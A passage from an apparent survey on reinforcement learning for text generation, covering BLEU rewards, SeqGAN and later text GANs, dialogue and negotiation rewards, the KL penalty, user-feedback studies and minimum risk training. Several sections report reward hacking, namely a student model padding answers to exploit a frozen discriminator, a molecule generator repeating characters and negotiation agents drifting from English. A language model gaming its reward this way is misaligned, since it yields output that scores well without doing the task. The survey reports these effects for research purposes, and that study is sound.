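| COMETKiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| Both | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

For Chinese to English, training with BLEU as the reward raised the BLEU score by more than five points but lowered both learned scores. Training with COMETKiwi as the reward lowered BLEU and raised both learned scores. This is good evidence that the choice of reward matters, although Feng and colleagues relied on automatic scores rather than human ratings. For English to Chinese, training on BLEU raised all three scores.

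BLEU can also work well as a reward. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used it to train language models to follow general instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached when trained with a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences). Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from the two versions. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues attributed their success to stronger starting models, better reference answers and better algorithms. A crude reward may therefore do less harm when the model already writes well. If so, the weakness of the models of 2016 and 2017 was part of the problem.

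Better rewards have narrowed the gap between automatic scores and human judgement but haven't closed it. Google's translation researchers later returned to reinforcement learning, with rewards mostly from learned measures of quality. According to their *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning improved one such measure on all 55 language pairs tested. For English to German, the largest model's automatic error score fell by 27%. But when professional translators marked the errors in a different set of texts, that model did no better than the original for that pair (2.3 against 2.2, where lower is better). It did better than the original on seven of the ten pairs they checked, about equally well on the two into German, and worse from Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names.

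## Adversarial text generation, 2016 to 2019

A network might learn a better reward than BLEU or ROUGE. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, train two networks against each other. A generator produces examples, and a discriminator estimates the probability D that an example is real. The discriminator learns to assign a high D to real examples and a low D to generated ones, while the generator learns to produce examples that receive a high D. By 2016, GANs had produced realistic images.

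For text, adversarial training seemed to address both standard complaints about maximum likelihood. The generator trains on its own output, which should prevent exposure bias, and the discriminator replaces a word-matching score.

In an image GAN, the discriminator's gradient indicates how to change each pixel to make the image more realistic, and training uses it to update the generator's parameters. Words are discrete, so a text generator cannot make "cat" 1% more like "dog" the way an image generator can make a pixel 1% brighter. The discriminator, like BLEU, therefore gives a text generator no useful gradient, and REINFORCE again works without one.

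### SeqGAN

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, used D as the reward. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train the generator, a recurrent network, by maximum likelihood on human text.
2. Sample texts from the generator and train the discriminator to distinguish them from human ones.
3. Sample another text. After each token, let the generator finish the partial text at random N times, and average D over the N results. This average is the token's reward.
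4. Update the generator with REINFORCE, using each token's own reward.
5. After one or more updates, sample fresh texts, retrain the discriminator on them and an equal number of human texts, and return to step 3.

The random completions in step 3 address the problem Williams had described, that a single reward at the end spreads credit evenly over all the steps. If most completions of a partial sentence score badly, its latest token gets a low reward even if the tokens before it were good. This requires a lot of extra sampling. A 20-token text needs N completions at each of 19 positions, or 19N additional texts.

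SeqGAN wrote sentences without any input, so there was no reference translation or summary to compare them with. Yu and colleagues therefore built an artificial test around a recurrent network with random parameters, which they called the oracle. They treated the oracle as the true source of a language and used it to generate 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens each. They then sampled 100,000 sequences from each trained generator and calculated the average negative log-probability that the oracle assigned to them, where a lower score is better.

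| Source of the sequences | Oracle score |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10.310 |
| Maximum likelihood | 9.038 |
| Scheduled sampling | 8.985 |
| Reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward | 8.946 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 |
| The oracle itself | 5.750 |

The last figure comes from *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2017). By that figure, SeqGAN closed about 9% of the gap between maximum likelihood and the oracle. SeqGAN's results on Chinese poems looked better. Seventy experts judged whether each of 60 poems was written by a human. They said yes for 42% of the likelihood-trained model's poems, 54% of SeqGAN's and 60% of the real ones.

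Many variants followed. Guo and colleagues' LeakGAN passed the discriminator's internal features to the generator at every step, which lowered the oracle score to 7.038. *MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) had the generator fill in blanks in real texts and gave it a separate reward for each token.

### Temperature and the quality-diversity curve

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The program divides the logits by the temperature, α, before converting them into probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/α and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As α approaches 0, the model always picks its most probable token. Changing the temperature requires no training.

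In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) varied the sampling temperature of an ordinary likelihood-trained model. The model, trained on news, produced ungrammatical text at a temperature of 2 and good, varied sentences at 0.7. At 0, it produced the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

They then ran the oracle test. Their ordinary model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, slightly worse than the one Yu and colleagues had used. It scored 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, while the best adversarial model in the comparison scored 6.91. But the oracle's own sequences score 5.75, so a score of 5.50 is better than a perfect imitation would get. A generator can improve its score by repeating a few very probable sequences, so the score cannot distinguish a better model from a more repetitive one.

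Caccia and colleagues proposed measuring quality and diversity together. They sampled from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which gave a curve for each model. If one model has higher quality than another at every level of diversity, it is better whatever balance the user wants.

One measure of quality on news sentences was BLEU, with the whole test set as the reference. The measure of diversity was Self-BLEU, which compares each generated sentence with the model's other sentences, so a lower score means more variety. The table gives both scores for word sequences of up to five words.

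| Source | BLEU | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The ordinary model beats LeakGAN on both measures. It has higher quality than SeqGAN but less diversity, so this row alone doesn't show which of those two is better. The full curve shows that the ordinary model is better, because it has higher quality at every level of diversity. The adversarial scores came from *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a survey by the creators of SeqGAN and LeakGAN, so the critics did not weaken these models by reimplementing them poorly.

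Caccia and colleagues also built an adversarial system that combined SeqGAN with features of LeakGAN and MaskGAN, which they could switch on and off. They ran 300 trials on each dataset to find the system's best settings. The ordinary model used the same code with adversarial training turned off, and it outperformed the adversarial system throughout with only 50 trials per dataset. Fedus, first author of *MaskGAN*, co-wrote the study.

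The best adversarial versions had the smallest learning rates and a lot of pretraining, so they had not moved far from the likelihood-trained model. The diversity of the output also dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Part of what looked like better writing was therefore an effect that a lower temperature gives for nothing. (Concentrating probability on a few likely tokens, or peakiness, later became central to a dispute about machine translation.)

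### An independent evaluation

In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018), Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly reached a similar conclusion without varying the temperature. They gave each model 100 tuning trials and retrained the best version seven times. Three raters scored each of 200 sentences per model from 1 to 5 for grammar and clarity. They also calculated a Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of real and generated sentences after another network has turned them into vectors. The distance depends on both quality and diversity, and lower is better.

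| Model | BLEU | Fréchet distance | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.204 | 0.273 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN, one reward per sentence | 0.225 | 0.316 | 3.49 |
| SeqGAN, random completions | 0.213 | 0.348 | 2.78 |
| GAN without reinforcement learning | 0.197 | 1.464 | 1.40 |

Real sentences had an average rating of 4.27. Human raters judged the simplest SeqGAN slightly better than the ordinary model, but the difference of 0.12 is within the variation between runs (0.22). The version with random completions, the compute-heavy part of the original method, did worse than the simplest one.

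The GAN in the last row avoids reinforcement learning by passing the generator's full probabilities to the discriminator instead of a chosen token, so the gradient can flow back to the generator. Its sentences included "a little girl is wearing dogss". It was not pretrained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. BLEU scores barely reflected the difference between this model and the ordinary one.

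When Semeniuta and colleagues used the Fréchet distance to choose settings, they ended up with the lowest available learning rate for the adversarial stage, which amounted to leaving that stage out. In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training made SeqGAN worse at predicting real text, raising its loss on held-out Wikipedia text from 1.85 to 1.99 bits per character. That measure favours maximum likelihood training, which minimises it directly.

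### ScratchGAN

All the competitive systems so far had begun with maximum-likelihood training. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) introduced a competitive system, ScratchGAN, that did not. Its generator wrote random words at the start of training, although some versions used pretrained word vectors.

A discriminator that scores only whole sentences is useless at the start of training, because every generated sentence is obviously fake and gets about the same reward. ScratchGAN's discriminator instead scored the text after every word, giving each word a reward of 2D − 1. A random generator is unlikely to write a plausible sentence but has a fair chance of starting with a plausible word, so it can learn to do that first and then extend the plausible part.

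The team also used large batches of samples to reduce gradient variance, and several standard techniques to stop the discriminator from memorising the training sentences. Larger batches brought the biggest improvement. Training did not collapse in any of 50 runs from different random starts. ScratchGAN reached a Fréchet distance of 0.015 on news sentences, compared with 0.084 for a version of SeqGAN without pretraining.

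High variance and a huge search space were therefore not absolute barriers in 2019, at least for single sentences with a vocabulary of about 5,700 words. But ScratchGAN was only roughly as good as a model trained in the ordinary way, by maximum likelihood. It did slightly better on Fréchet distance and worse on a test of diversity. Its perplexity on real news was 154, compared with 42 for the maximum-likelihood model and 5,725 for a random one.

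A short derivation helps to explain why there was so little to gain. Let p*(x) be the true probability of a sentence x in human text and p(x) the generator's probability. Suppose the reward is the ratio of the two. Then the REINFORCE gradient is

E[ (p*(x)/p(x)) ∇log p(x) ] = Σ p(x) (p*(x)/p(x)) ∇log p(x) = Σ p*(x) ∇log p(x)

which is the average gradient of ordinary maximum-likelihood training. With this reward, a perfect discriminator would only lead back to the usual method by a noisier route. Other rewards based on D give different updates, but the discriminator still learns about human writing from the same sentences that maximum likelihood uses. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues hoped it would generalise from them in a more useful way. A human rating or an automatic check of an answer, by contrast, adds information that was not in the training text.

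### Why so many papers reported progress

The usual scores did not measure diversity. A model that repeats one good sentence can get a perfect BLEU score when the whole test set is the reference, and the oracle score has the same flaw. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019) showed the effect on image captions. An adversarial model called RankGAN beat maximum likelihood on BLEU by 0.569 to 0.507, but lost by 0.224 to 0.322 on a score that also falls when the model leaves out common phrases.

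Similarly, raters who see one or two texts at a time cannot notice that a model keeps writing much the same thing. Raters preferred MaskGAN's film reviews to those of its likelihood-trained counterpart by 44% to 18%, but MaskGAN produced less varied text, and its perplexity on real text had risen to 400. Without a comparison at lower temperatures, it's unclear how much of the preference was due to better writing.

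Adding Self-BLEU does not fully solve the problem. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tested a simple statistical model that picks each word based only on the previous four. Its sentences were very poor, but it scored 20.67 on BLEU, against 20.73 for real text, and slightly better than real text on Self-BLEU. This weakens the part of Caccia and colleagues' case that depends on BLEU. They found the same ranking with scores based on language models, but those scores may favour models trained as language models. The evidence that adversarial training brought no clear benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was worse on every count.

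The baselines were often weak or missing. On real text, Guo and colleagues compared LeakGAN only with other adversarial models, in both BLEU tests and human evaluation. They also lowered its temperature when generating samples, which may explain part of its lead. Semeniuta and colleagues criticised reporting only the best run, since the best results usually came from a lucky random start. Caccia and colleagues found that most of the official implementations tended to collapse into repetitive output, which made the published results hard to reproduce.

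The reward was not a reliable measure of progress because the discriminator that produced it kept changing. If the discriminator's score for generated text rises during training, the generator may have improved or the discriminator may have become worse. Yu and colleagues found that the discriminator's scores became misleading when they updated the generator many times before retraining the discriminator. With a fixed reward such as BLEU, researchers can tell whether training has raised it. In adversarial training, they had to rely on outside scores, which were flawed, to choose settings and decide when to stop.

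### Adversarial rewards since 2025

Researchers have returned to the idea with large pretrained models. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it for distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The discriminator started as a copy of the student and learned to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's. The student then trained with GRPO, using the discriminator's score as its reward.

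Another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers. On the main test set, the largest student's score rose from 50.0 to 50.6 with ordinary likelihood training on the teacher's answers, and to 52.1 with adversarial training. The teacher scored 51.7. On three other test sets, ordinary training left the largest student's score unchanged or lowered it, while adversarial training raised it by 1.3 to 1.7 points. The team used GPT-4o's grades to pick the best version from each training run, which may have inflated the figures. But in nearly all comparisons, human annotators also preferred the adversarial version more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

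The changing reward was an advantage here. When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept training the discriminator, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps.

Loss of diversity may also matter less in this setting, because someone who asks a chatbot a question usually needs just one good answer. SeqGAN, by contrast, was supposed to imitate the full range of a collection of texts, so narrow output was a failure. In a toy experiment, the adversarial student did concentrate on the outputs of the teacher that it could reproduce well, while likelihood training spread the student's probability over all the teacher's outputs.

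Training still began with imitation, as both networks learned from the teacher's answers before the adversarial stage. When the team skipped this step for the 7-billion-parameter student, its score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, close to the 49.2 from ordinary training alone. Even without it, the student could already follow instructions before training began.

Other recent work applies adversarial rewards where automatic checking is impossible or incomplete. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) both use examples of good answers to train models to reason, without a program that can check new answers. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines an adversarial reward with a reward from automatic checking, and counts the discriminator's score only if the answer passes the check. Its discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps and keeps a store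 of recent answers to avoid forgetting earlier ones. *GLARE* (2026), which uses an adversarial reward to forecast social dynamics, warns against treating the discriminator's score as a fixed measure of quality.

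## Learning from conversation partners and human ratings, 2016 to 2019

The discriminators in SeqGAN and similar systems could learn about quality only from the human text that maximum-likelihood training already used. Over the same years, other researchers looked for rewards outside that text by writing rules for good conversation, scoring the outcomes of negotiations, and collecting users' reactions and ratings.

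### Hand-written rewards for conversation

BLEU is a poor guide to the quality of a conversation, because a message can have many good replies that share no words. Likelihood training has a problem of its own here. "I don't know" is common in dialogue and fits almost any message, so chatbots of the time often fell back on it. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to correct this with a reward that a program could calculate for every reply. It had three parts:

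- **Ease of answering (weight 0.25).** The team listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". The reward rises as an ordinary chatbot becomes less likely to answer with one of them.
- **New information (weight 0.25).** The reward falls if the reply is too similar to the same speaker's previous turn.
- **Coherence (weight 0.5).** The reward is high if the reply is probable given the conversation, and the previous turn is also probable given the reply. The second condition penalises replies that would fit anything.

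The model was first trained on about 80 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Two copies of it then generated conversations of up to five turns, and the team used REINFORCE to make high-scoring conversations more likely.

The baseline was a chatbot that generated several replies and picked the most coherent. The new model's simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average before someone gave a dull or repetitive reply, compared with 3.40 for the baseline. The reward already penalised similar replies, so the human judgements are better evidence. Judges who read single replies preferred the new model 40% of the time and the baseline 36%. Judges who read whole five-turn conversations preferred the new model 72% of the time and the baseline 12%. But these conversations were between two copies of the same model, and none of the judges talked to it.

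The model could still get stuck in loops, such as repeatedly asking for a name and an age. Li and colleagues called the hand-written reward the fundamental problem and wrote that the system should ideally receive "real rewards from humans".

### Negotiation agents and language drift

A negotiation has a clearer measure of success than small talk. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a study from Facebook's AI laboratory, used a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player values the whole collection at 10 points but attaches different, secret values to the items. The players negotiate in writing, and each scores the value of their own share, or zero if they fail to agree.

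The team collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a recurrent network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the team trained it further against a copy of itself, using REINFORCE with the score as the reward.

When training updated both agents, their messages drifted away from human language. The reward depended only on the deal, so the agents could change their wording without lowering the reward. The team fixed this by freezing the partner, which had learned only from human negotiations. They also made one ordinary likelihood update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

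They also tested a planning method that requires no extra training. Before each turn, the agent samples 10 possible messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the message with the best average score. The table gives average scores, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
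|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Maximum likelihood with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 1.7 points against the simulated partner, but the gain did not carry over to people. When people accepted a deal, the trained agent scored slightly higher than the imitation model (6.4 versus 6.2), but more of its negotiations with people ended without a deal. The trained agents tended to keep rephrasing the same demand, which worked better on the imitation model than on humans. The simulated partner was a flawed substitute for people, as ROUGE was for readers.

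The language drift became a news story in the summer of 2017. According to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017), news outlets reported between July 30 and August 1 that Facebook had shut down its AI because the bots had begun to speak a non-human language. One outlet asked in its headline whether humans had just created Frankenstein. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) reports that the British stories all came from a single Facebook blog post published in June.

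That post, Facebook's *Deal or no deal*, had already explained why the team kept the second agent fixed. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* quoted Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, as saying that "there was no reward to sticking to English language". The researchers had changed a training set-up that gave them unusable output, and Lewis said the team had stopped the chats because it wanted bots that could talk to people. The Independent, which had run one of the alarming headlines, reported Lewis's explanation and added that the researchers had not been afraid or panicked. eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* reported a Facebook spokesperson's statement that the system was experimental and not production software.

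### The KL penalty

Lewis and colleagues needed human dialogues throughout training to keep their agent close to English. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, had already proposed a method that needs only a frozen copy of the pretrained model. Let p(y) be the probability that the frozen copy gives to a text y, and q(y) the probability that the model in training gives to it. The aim is to maximise

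J(q) = E[ r(y) ]/c − KL(q‖p), where KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y)/p(y) )

and the average is over texts that the model in training writes. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and grows when q makes texts common that p makes rare. The constant c sets the balance, with a smaller c giving the reward more weight.

The penalty can also be applied to each token by adding log p − log q to its reward. The log p term favours tokens with high probability under the pretrained model. The −log q term favours variety, which counters the near-deterministic output that had stalled Bahdanau and colleagues' actor.

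The best possible q has a simple form:

q*(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/c) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives J(q) = log Z − KL(q‖q*). A KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when q equals q*. Training therefore reweights the pretrained model's texts according to their reward.

Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies, and a flawed reward gives its highest score to gibberish. The last three columns show the best q for different values of c.

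| Reply | Reward | Pretrained model | c = 1 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 60% | 35.5% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Friendly | 1 | 39.9% | 64.1% | 85.9% | 1.8% |
| Gibberish | 2 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 11.8% | 98.2% |

Without a penalty, the best policy would always write gibberish. At c = 1 the model becomes friendlier and gibberish stays rare, but at c = 0.1 the penalty is too weak to stop the model from exploiting the flawed reward by writing gibberish. The penalty also works only if the pretrained model gives bad texts a low probability.

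Jaques and colleagues took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory, and credited work by Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and others between 2007 and 2012. They described their study as the first to use such methods to improve a model pretrained by maximum likelihood. In their main test, on melodies, they trained a recurrent network on 30,000 songs, then trained it to follow rules from music theory, such as staying in key. The second round of training cut the share of notes in excessively repeated runs from 63.3% to almost zero, and listeners significantly preferred the new melodies.

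When the team trained on the rules alone, the pretrained model gave the resulting notes a typical probability of only about 0.026, the same as picking at random from the 38 options at each step. The network had in effect lost what it had learned from real songs. In a second test, on drug-like molecules written as strings of characters, the model learned to score well by writing "N" repeatedly or a long row of Cs, and the team had to add penalties for both to the reward.

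### Reactions from chatbot users

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, combined the KL penalty with signals from real users. They put more than 40 chatbots online and recorded 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They then calculated rewards automatically from signals such as how positive the user sounded, how much the user typed and how often the user wrote "ha". Bots also received a smaller part of the reward for asking questions. The new models trained only on this fixed set of conversations, so the team could test them before letting anyone talk to them.

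Ninety paid workers then chatted with the bots and rated them on five scales of 1 to 7. The total averaged 11.9 for the basic model without a KL penalty and 14.7 for the best model with one. The bot trained without the penalty asked a question in every turn and always wrote the maximum of 30 tokens, often nonsensically, while the bot trained with it stayed fairly fluent and became more cheerful.

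The model trained with reinforcement learning drew more positive reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but its quality ratings were no better. The KL penalty had prevented the damage that reward training otherwise caused, but the reward still did not capture what makes a conversation good.

Users could also vote individual replies up or down, but they rarely did. A bot trained on these votes received a total rating of 13.0, compared with 15.4 for a bot trained on users' sentiment, although the margins of error overlapped. Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals were a more scalable way to learn human preferences than explicit feedback.

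### One rating for one translation

A website normally shows its users a single translation. If a user rates it, the system learns how good that translation was, but not where the mistakes are, what a correct version looks like or how any alternative would have scored. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. With only one rating, the system can't use Google's method of averaging the rewards of 15 translations of the same sentence, or the self-critical baseline, which requires a second score.

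Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, therefore trained a second network to predict the score and used its prediction as the baseline. They first tried Bahdanau and colleagues' critic but could not get reasonable results. That critic relied on the reference translation and a reward after every word, and bandit feedback provides neither.

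They simulated the raters with a program that calculated a sentence-level BLEU score and distorted it by rounding it to a few levels, adding random noise, or making it harsher or more generous. They matched the noise to human judgements of 7,200 sentences, in which a translation averaging 50 points out of 100 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80.

The models first learned from 186,000 German–English or 190,000 Chinese–English sentence pairs, then received a single rating for each of about 165,000 sentences. With undistorted ratings, BLEU on new text rose by 1.82 points for German and 0.86 for Chinese. Adding as much noise as human ratings contain reduced the gain in average sentence score by about 30%. When ratings could only be 0 or 1, the gain was still at least a point.

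These results suggested that ordinary users' ratings would be good enough. But the simulated noise was random error around a correct score, which cancels out over many ratings. Errors in real ratings might not cancel out, because users might be rating something other than what that score measured.

### Star ratings on eBay

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, ran the first test with real users. Shoppers on eBay had given 148,000 ratings of one to five stars to 69,412 product titles that the company's production system had translated from English into Spanish. The team used these ratings to improve a separate model that had not been trained on product titles.

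| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Random ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| All logged translations as correct answers | 34.47 |
| Only those with five stars | 34.35 |
| A random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

Real ratings worked no better than random ones. The model improved by about six points when it treated the logged translations as correct answers, but choosing the five-star ones was not significantly better than choosing at random. The model had learned from the translated product titles rather than from their ratings.

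Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). The annotators also agreed poorly with one another, perhaps because most titles are strings of keywords. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that some shoppers were rating the product, its picture or the whole purchase. A network trained to predict the star ratings overrated translations with serious errors. One translation model trained partly on the network's predictions raised the predicted rating but not BLEU.

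Search behaviour was more useful. When a shopper searches in Spanish and clicks on a translated title, the query shows which Spanish terms the shopper uses. The team had 164,065 such records and rewarded the words in each translation that matched the query. This raised BLEU to 34.52, compared with 34.39 for training on the same translations without the word rewards. The match between titles and queries, which the reward measured, improved more clearly, from 63.2% to 68.1%.

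This was discouraging for a company deciding whether to adopt the method, because its abundant user ratings were useless for training. The algorithm was probably not at fault, since similar methods worked on product titles when the team replaced the star ratings with simulated BLEU ratings.

### Reliable ratings and a learned reward

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected ratings under better conditions for *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They recruited university students fluent in German and English to judge 800 translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated each translation from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the translations in pairs.

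The team measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It was low for both methods, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Correcting for each person's tendency to rate high or low raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it further, to 0.51.

Because 800 translations are far too few to train a translation system directly, the team trained networks to predict the judgements. Such a network can score any number of new translations. One predicted the average rating. The other learned from the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer translation y₁ to y₂ with probability

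P(y₁ preferred) = e^r(y₁) / ( e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂) )

where r is the reward the network has to learn. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

The translation model had been trained on 5.9 million general sentence pairs but not on TED talks. The table compares human judgements with simulated ones calculated from BLEU.

| Reward for the TED talks | BLEU, simulated judgements | BLEU, human judgements |
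|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| The judgements themselves | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Network trained on comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Network trained on ratings | 28.2 | 28.1 |

Human judgements worked almost as well as clean simulated ones, so at this scale their noise did little harm. The small amount of feedback was a bigger limit, since reinforcement learning reached 32.5 when a program scored every new translation against a reference. About 80% of the reward networks' training examples came from 90,000 other translations with BLEU scores, which were added to prevent overfitting, so the gain of 1.1 points does not come from human ratings alone. The study also evaluated the final translations only with automatic scores, not human judgements.

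Other researchers had no suitable feedback. *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) proposed that users highlight the correct parts of a translation, which takes less effort than correcting it. No dataset of such highlights existed, so the experiments used simulated ones.

### What was still missing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a reward model on human comparisons, then training a pretrained language model to score well on it, with a KL penalty. All these parts existed by the end of 2018. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on human comparisons and used reinforcement learning to train a pretrained model against it. They had no KL penalty, but they sampled at a low temperature to keep translations close to those the reward model had been trained on. Jaques and colleagues used the penalty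 but had no learned model of human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined the parts for language models in 2019.

These studies were limited mainly by weak starting models and too few reliable human ratings. The models had learned from data for a single task, such as translation or subtitle dialogue, and many still wrote poorly. Reliable human judgements numbered in the hundreds or low thousands, and the one large collection, eBay's, was useless as a reward. No one in these studies collected new ratings as the model changed. New ratings would have exposed outputs that the reward model overrated. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) observed that researchers had still barely studied how best to learn from real human feedback.

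## The 2019 test of reinforcement learning in machine translation

Reliable human ratings were scarce, but translation researchers had millions of reference translations and could automatically score any output against them. Translation therefore tested whether plentiful rewards were enough to make reinforcement learning work well. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) argued that reinforcement learning usually achieved little there, and that the gains other teams had reported might not come from the reward.

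### Minimum risk training

One of the methods they criticised was minimum risk training, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, had adapted from older translation systems. "Risk" here means average loss, so minimising it should be the same as maximising the average reward. For each source sentence, the network samples 100 translations. The program removes duplicates, adds the human reference, and gives each candidate y in the resulting set the weight

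Q(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α

where P(y) is the network's probability for y and the sum runs over the set. Training then maximises the weighted average reward, Σ Q(y) r(y), with a sentence-level version of BLEU as the reward. The gradient is

α Σ Q(y) ( r(y) − r̄ ) ∇log P(y)

where r̄ is the weighted average reward of the set, which serves as a built-in baseline, much like GRPO's. The constant α controls how far the weights depend on the network's probabilities. Shen and colleagues set it to 0.005, at which a candidate a million times as probable as another gets only 7% more weight. Raising α to 0.1 made BLEU fall sharply.

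The team started from a recurrent network trained by maximum likelihood. Minimum risk training raised its BLEU score by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese–English test sets. Scores rose from 29.88 to 31.30 on English–French and from 16.45 to 18.02 on English–German. The Chinese gains may have been larger because those test sets had four references per sentence, or because Chinese is less like English than French and German are. Two people compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred the minimum risk version about 54% of the time and the maximum likelihood version about 23%. Google's raters saw no improvement a year later, but the gain in Google's test was only 0.81 BLEU.

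Other researchers also used the method. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), which describes a competition entry, used the same α with 20 samples per sentence. The expected-risk training of Edunov and colleagues was a version of the same method.

Choshen and colleagues proved that minimum risk training does not, in general, maximise the expected reward. Their counterexample is a model with one parameter, θ, and three possible outputs:

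| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | θ | 1 |
| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ², which is highest at θ = 0.25, but minimum risk training with two samples at a time and α = 1 settles at about θ = 0.295. The error arises because a candidate can gain weight only at the expense of the others in the sample, whereas in the true objective it takes probability from all possible outputs.

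The proof removes the theoretical guarantee but gives little indication of how much this matters in practice. In this example, training settles at an expected reward of 0.5605, compared with a maximum of 0.5625.

### Small gains on strong systems

The recurrent networks of 2015 left a lot of room for improvement. By 2018 the best translation systems used the Transformer, introduced in 2017, which relates all the tokens in a text to one another directly instead of reading them in order. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) tested REINFORCE on Transformers trained on 4.5 million English–German or 24 million English–Chinese sentence pairs. (This team, partly from Microsoft, is not the Google team led by a different Wu.) As in Bahdanau and colleagues' method, the reward for each token was the change it made in the score of the partial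 translation. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over at least five runs.

| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| REINFORCE on beam search outputs | 27.04 | 34.28 | 24.47 |
| REINFORCE on random samples | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| The same with a learned baseline | 27.25 | 34.43 | 24.73 |
| Random samples, mixed with likelihood training | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

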